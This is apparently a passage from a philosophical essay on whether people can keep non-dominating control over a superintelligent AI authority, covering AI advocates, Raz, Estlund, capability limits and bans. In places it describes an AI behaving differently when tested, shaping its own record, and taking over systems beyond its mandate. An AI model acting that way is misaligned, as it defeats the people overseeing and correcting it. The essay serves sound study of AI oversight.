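The first condition gives each person a share of the control, which a balance between systems doesn't. Without the second, the advocate would be another guardian. The fifth is the hardest to meet because people must themselves control a practical override. If another AI system enforced the result, the residents would depend on that system's willingness to act for them.

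Somebody would also have to settle disagreements between the advocate and the authority. A human judge could do so if the dispute depended on a point she could check, as it did with the soap factory. Otherwise she would be guessing. An AI judge might do better, but people would then need a way to check it, and if they added another system to watch it, they would need a way to check that system too.

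They could partly avoid this by deciding in advance what happens when nobody can tell who is right. The town might bar a closure for as long as two independent advocates oppose it with the residents' support. The judge would only have to count objections. This rule would block some good decisions, and it would be a poor one for an epidemic, when doing nothing could be the most dangerous choice. Rost suggests restricting an AI authority to areas where people can assess its results, which would also leave fewer disputes for such a rule to settle.

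People could also reserve some decisions entirely for themselves. Brooks quotes John Braithwaite and Pettit's view that a child needs to know that "in a certain domain, however limited, he has more-or-less unconditional sovereignty". A town that kept control of its schools or planning rules wouldn't need an advocate on those matters, but it would need to be sure that the systems couldn't overrule it.

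For everything else, people would have to judge the advocates. This is easier than judging the authority, because people could compare several advocates, plant mistakes for them to find and check whether they followed instructions, all without understanding every argument an advocate makes. But these tests work only if advocates behave in them as they do in real cases, and a system far more capable than its examiners might be able to tell when it is being tested. AI advocates can therefore give people contestatory control over an authority they can't judge for themselves, but only if the gap in capability between people and the advocates is small enough for people to tell whether the advocates are working for them.

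## Accepting, limiting or refusing a superior power

If the gap in capability turns out to be too wide for people to judge even their own advocates, they would have no contestatory control over a superior authority and would have to decide whether they wanted one at all. They might accept its domination in exchange for what it could do for them, or conclude that it had a right to rule whether or not they controlled it. They might also limit its power to a level they could tolerate, or refuse to create it.

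### Domination for the right reasons

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people, but denies that this settles whether they should want one. He applies Sparrow's argument to God. An omnipotent and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could control it, overthrow it or look it in the eye as an equal. If we should not want anything to dominate us, we should not want God to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe in God, and Luck thinks they have to reject one of Sparrow's premises. He adds the case of an alien civilisation that could interfere with us but is too wise and benevolent to do so unless it was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed.

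Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be free, if that means as free as possible. He compares two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that transform them and slowly make them decadent. To protect their luxury, the people plan to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the system can't act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though people in it have a master. He concludes that we should want to be optimally free, which means having as much freedom as we can while something is still able to overrule us for the right reasons. A good dominator would not interfere with a parent who scolded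 a child slightly too harshly, but would stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

Republicans can accept much of this. They never thought freedom included the power to destroy other people, and a law against assault doesn't dominate a violent man who shares in controlling the law. In the first future, humanity is the unchecked master, so the example supports checking humanity, which need not mean giving it a master. Luck could reply that nobody else in his story can stop the attack. If so, either the aliens or the humans will have a master, and it would be hard to prefer the master that commits the massacre.

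Luck therefore seems right that avoiding domination is not always worth what we would give up. Sparrow nearly concedes this when he allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become AI's pets, though he calls the prospect a threat and not a promise. The concession changes how people should decide whether to build a superintelligence, which Luck compares to boarding a plane. If the best you could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, you could stay at home without working out the odds, but if the best outcome is good, you need to know how likely it is.

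But the people subject to a dominator may be unable to judge whether it has the right reasons. In a hypothetical third future, the system mistakes a harmless expedition for an attack and stops it. The people protest that they meant no harm, and the system gives an explanation that nobody can fault. The decadent people in Luck's second future would also protest and be given an explanation, so neither population could tell from this which future it was living in. The problem doesn't arise for Luck's God, who is good by definition, whereas a machine is good only if its makers succeeded in making it so. The makers would have to assess its reasons before giving it power, and everyone else would have to rely on their assessment. Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

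Pettit remarked in 1997 that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain a republican regime, which gives Luck's view some further support. He had just recommended protections for people against one another and the state, and he admitted that these might amount to "an unattainable wish-list". If human beings are too corruptible to put them into practice, people will have masters anyway, and a good artificial master might leave them freer than human ones would. The comparison is fair, but people can fight human domination with strikes, votes and revolts, and have often reduced it. They would have no such remedy against a superintelligence they had accepted if it turned out to be a bad master.

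### Authority as a service

A defender of the superior party might say that people's control was never what gave a ruler the right to rule. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of this kind, the service conception of authority, and restated it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). On his view, an authority is legitimate if it helps people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

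- People act more in line with the reasons that apply to them if they let the authority guide them than if they don't.
- The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who wants the marina to run well and has no strong feelings about water toys will probably do better by obeying the board than by making her own rules. The board has already considered the arguments for and against the toys, so its rule is meant to replace her view of those arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this surrendering one's judgement to the authority,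 though perhaps only on a limited range of questions.

None of these conditions requires elections, contestation or an ability to follow the authority's reasoning. A superintelligence could apparently meet them better than any human government, and Rost calls Raz's theory the most promising path to legitimacy for government by AI. The second condition would also exclude it from some decisions, such as whom you should marry, because choosing your own husband is probably more important than choosing the best one, even if a system might know who that is.

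But Raz also held that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must actually have a reliable belief that their ruler meets the conditions. If they must, authority is compatible with relying on one's own judgement, because each person judges whom to obey. If they need not, a government can have authority over citizens who mistakenly reject it, as other parts of Raz's work imply. Neither reading helps a superior party much. On the first, people need a way to assess it, but they were supposed to have lost the ability to do so. On the second, it might have a right to their obedience even though they had no good reason to think it did.

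Most people would assess a superior party by its record, but as Rost warns, such a party can shape its record. It can do this without falsifying anything. Suppose an AI authority tells the farmers in one valley what to plant and when. After ten years they harvest 20 per cent more than farmers in the next valley, who don't use it. But the system may have chosen crops that yield well for ten years and exhaust the soil in twenty, because it expected people to judge it after ten. Its planting plans may also have drawn water from the river that both valleys share, widening the gap by reducing the neighbours' harvest. And if every valley used the system, people would have nothing to compare its record with.

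People could design better comparisons by choosing by lot which of forty distant valleys would follow the system's advice, and by testing the soil as well as weighing the harvest. That might establish the system's authority over planting, at least for a while, but it would be much harder to run such an experiment on a country's foreign policy. Placani adds that people may be unable to compare the value of acting on better reasons with the value of deciding for themselves, a problem that no experiment solves. A town might agree that the system would design a better school curriculum and still not know whether that outweighed the value of designing its own.

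A republican would not be satisfied even if the authority fully deserved its record. If it began to serve people badly, it would immediately lose its legitimacy under Raz's theory but keep its power. The theory describes when people ought to obey, whereas non-domination depends on what they can do when they no longer should. Someone who adopts Raz's theory here therefore gives up the protection of non-domination and must assume that the authority will continue to deserve obedience.

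### Knowing best and being boss

Other philosophers deny that good service creates a right to rule. Suppose your neighbour is so much better with money that you would be richer if you did whatever she said. You would have an excellent reason to take her advice, but she would have no right to give you orders. Stephen Darwall similarly objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. The objection is strongest where the consequences fall mainly on you. But if the neighbour were the only person who knew how to evacuate a burning building, it would seem to matter little that nobody had put her in charge.

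The philosopher Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. People who commit it forget to ask, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but Estlund thinks her right to treat him comes mainly from his consent. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument he opposes, which is that political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Defenders of democracy have often replied that there are no true answers or that no elite knows them. A superintelligence might make the second reply useless, so it matters that Estlund instead rejects the claim that those who know the answers should rule.

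Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, meaning roughly all except those that are crazy or vicious. A qualified view need not be true. Even if the pope knew God's will, the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because their doubts would still count. Estlund thinks democracy tends to produce better decisions than tossing a coin, and doesn't require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. He compares it with trial by jury. If a jury properly acquits a man, a neighbour who knows for certain that he is guilty still may not lock him in her cellar. A machine that was right more often than juries would be in the same position as the neighbour, unless something other than its accuracy gave it the right to overrule them.

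*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) draws a similar distinction between justifying a decision and justifying the power to make it. If a system closes the right hospital, the closure is justified, but the way the system reached the decision may not be, and the system may not have had the right to make it.

In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund allowed that there can be legitimate bosses but said that "because I know best" doesn't make anyone a boss. Caplan answered, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that knowing best seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us", and that the appeal to general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. He has a point about majorities, which can be wrong. But Estlund's view doesn't rest on numbers alone, since on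 his account a majority that decided worse than a coin flip would have no authority either.

Two features of Estlund's theory might support a superintelligence's claim to authority. First, Estlund thinks people can reasonably reject, among other things, an invidious comparison between wiser and less wise citizens. Giving authority to a machine that surpassed everybody would not rank any citizen above another. Second, he thinks people can come under an authority by wrongly refusing to consent to it. In his example, someone who has recently helped you a great deal asks you to help clean his garage under his direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, your refusal has no effect, and you have a duty to do as he asks. Similarly, if a superintelligence could direct a vaccination campaign that would save millions of lives, and people would be wrong to refuse its direction, it might have authority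 over them whether or not they consented.

The system would have much less authority than a government, though. Estlund says the man with the garage gains no right to force you. Refusing is wrong only if you have good reason to believe that the campaign will work and that the system won't use its position for something else, so people could reasonably refuse a system they had no way to assess. In any case, a duty to follow medical instructions during an epidemic would not require them to give the system a power they could never take back.

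### Keeping the power small

Since domination comes in degrees, people who can't avoid a superior power might still reduce how easily it can interfere with them and how much of their lives it covers. They could give it a narrow mandate, use it only for tasks whose results they can check, and choose systems that are not far more capable than the people and tools that oversee them. Accepting a power limited in this way might be consistent with the republican ideal, because Pettit requires only adequate security in the basic liberties. For example, a system that could only set the timing of traffic lights would pose little threat to freedom of religion.

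Tasks differ a good deal in how far people can check the results.

| Task | What people could check for themselves | What they would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out ambulances | How long patients waited | Whether another system would have saved more of them |
| Setting interest rates | Whether inflation met its target | The reasons for a miss |
| Verifying a weapons treaty | Whether a laboratory it reported was there | Whether it had overlooked or ignored others |
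| Watching for threats to human survival | Very little, unless it failed | Whether the threats it reported were real |

Rost includes the last two tasks among his examples of a limited mandate, but he also proposes restricting an AI authority to areas where people can assess its results, which seems to exclude most or all of the work these tasks involve. Human institutions do these tasks badly, so a superior intelligence would be especially useful for them. People who insist on checkable results will therefore often have to do without help where they need it most.

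Another way to limit a system is to let it advise but not decide. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed the COMPAS program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost observes that this works while the gap in ability between the program and the judge is modest, because the judge can still form her own opinion. If she could not tell when the program was wrong, she would either follow it every time or depart from it at random.

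Keeping the gap bounded also means giving up some benefits. Suppose a region can choose between two hospital systems. Trials suggest that one would prevent 100 deaths a year, but nobody could judge its decisions. The other would prevent 80, and auditors could follow most of what it did. If the trials are accurate, about 20 more people would die each year under the second system. That is a large loss to accept for the ability to object, and a council that chose the second system would have to defend its choice to the families. It could argue that a system nobody understands may behave differently after the trials, and that a fault in it could go unnoticed for years. It could also argue that people have reason to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better. Rost finds this idea in the principle of subsidiarity, which has been used to defend local government on the ground that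 self-government is valuable in its own right, an argument that a superior authority can't answer just by performing better.

A more serious difficulty is that domination depends on what a system can do, even when its mandate forbids it. If a system with authority over ambulances could also take over the hospitals' computers, the patients inside would be in its power from the first day, even if such a takeover were illegal. Limiting a system's access, equipment and abilities therefore reduces domination more reliably than limiting its permissions. But a region that accepts weaker systems gains little security if a company or another country builds a stronger one that can interfere with its residents. People can limit the gap in capability only if everyone who could widen it refrains from doing so.

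### Refusing to create it

Sparrow argues that if there is a real risk that AI research will produce a superintelligence, we should rethink whether to do the research at all, and should try to make it as unacceptable as developing chemical or biological weapons. He notes that many writers consider this hopeless because they believe people will invent anything they can. In a footnote he points out that genetic engineers might equally create superintelligent tapirs, yet nobody worries about being displaced by them. Others expect a friendly superintelligence to bring enormous benefits. Sparrow replies that the benefits would have to be spectacular to justify losing our freedom, and he suspects that people who work for very powerful companies are inclined to overlook that loss.

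His proposal has since entered public debate. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement by the non-profit Future of Life Institute that calls for international action to prevent uncontrolled development of superintelligence. The House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. Some researchers, including Anthony Aguirre, have argued that nobody may develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

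For a republican, the word "uncontrolled" leaves open who must have control. A company might have perfect control over its superintelligence while the public had none over the company, leaving everyone else to live at the company's discretion. The demand for consent goes further, but people can consent to something that dominates them, as the Roman slave contract showed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke held that consent cannot give any authority the power to enslave people. A vote today also could not settle the matter for people born later. Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man whom others have carried on board a ship, and who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. His staying doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. People born under a superintelligence would have no way to leave at all. A lack of consent is therefore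 a good reason to wait, but obtaining consent would not be enough to make the system's power acceptable.

Refusal keeps people's existing control over their rulers. It also replaces a kind of domination that republicans may be unable to remedy with one they have been working on for centuries. A ban would need an enforcer, probably an inspectorate with intrusive powers over laboratories and data centres, and this body could dominate people too. But its officials would be human beings, whom journalists, judges and rival experts could understand and challenge.

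A society that holds off on creating a superior intelligence gives up everything that intelligence might have done in the meantime. If it would have cured a disease, a later change of policy can't help the people who die of that disease during the wait. But a society that waits can still change its mind next year, which may be impossible once it has created a superior power. An equal chance of being wrong in either direction therefore favours waiting, though waiting isn't always right, since the disease might be very bad and the risk small.

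The most serious objection is that the ban might not hold. Sparrow's comparison with biological weapons is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly ran a very large programme for about two decades. AI would tempt governments more than biological weapons do, because each improvement short of superintelligence is useful in itself. But training the most capable systems takes huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory, at least until someone finds a cheaper method. If only one party broke the ban, it might end up with the only superintelligence, and everyone who had complied would be at its mercy. Refusal therefore depends on people detecting cheating early enough to stop it.

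Slowing AI development would require less of governments than a ban, but it would only postpone the loss of control if nobody improved the methods of checking AI systems in the meantime. Suppose that, on some scale of ability, AI systems improve by 100 points a year and the checks by 60. If the two start level and the checks stop working once the systems are 200 points ahead, people have five years. Slowing the systems' improvement to 80 points a year would give them ten years, and at 60 or below the checks would never stop working. This holds only if the checks keep improving by 60 points a year, and a slowdown could reduce that rate if they depend on the same research.

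Rost thinks that responsible people should both try to prevent a superintelligence and prepare to govern one. That seems sensible, since a ban may fail and a superintelligence with limited authority is better than one with unlimited authority. But people can impose a ban or a limit only on developers they can still inspect and overrule, so they can't put off preparing until prevention has failed.
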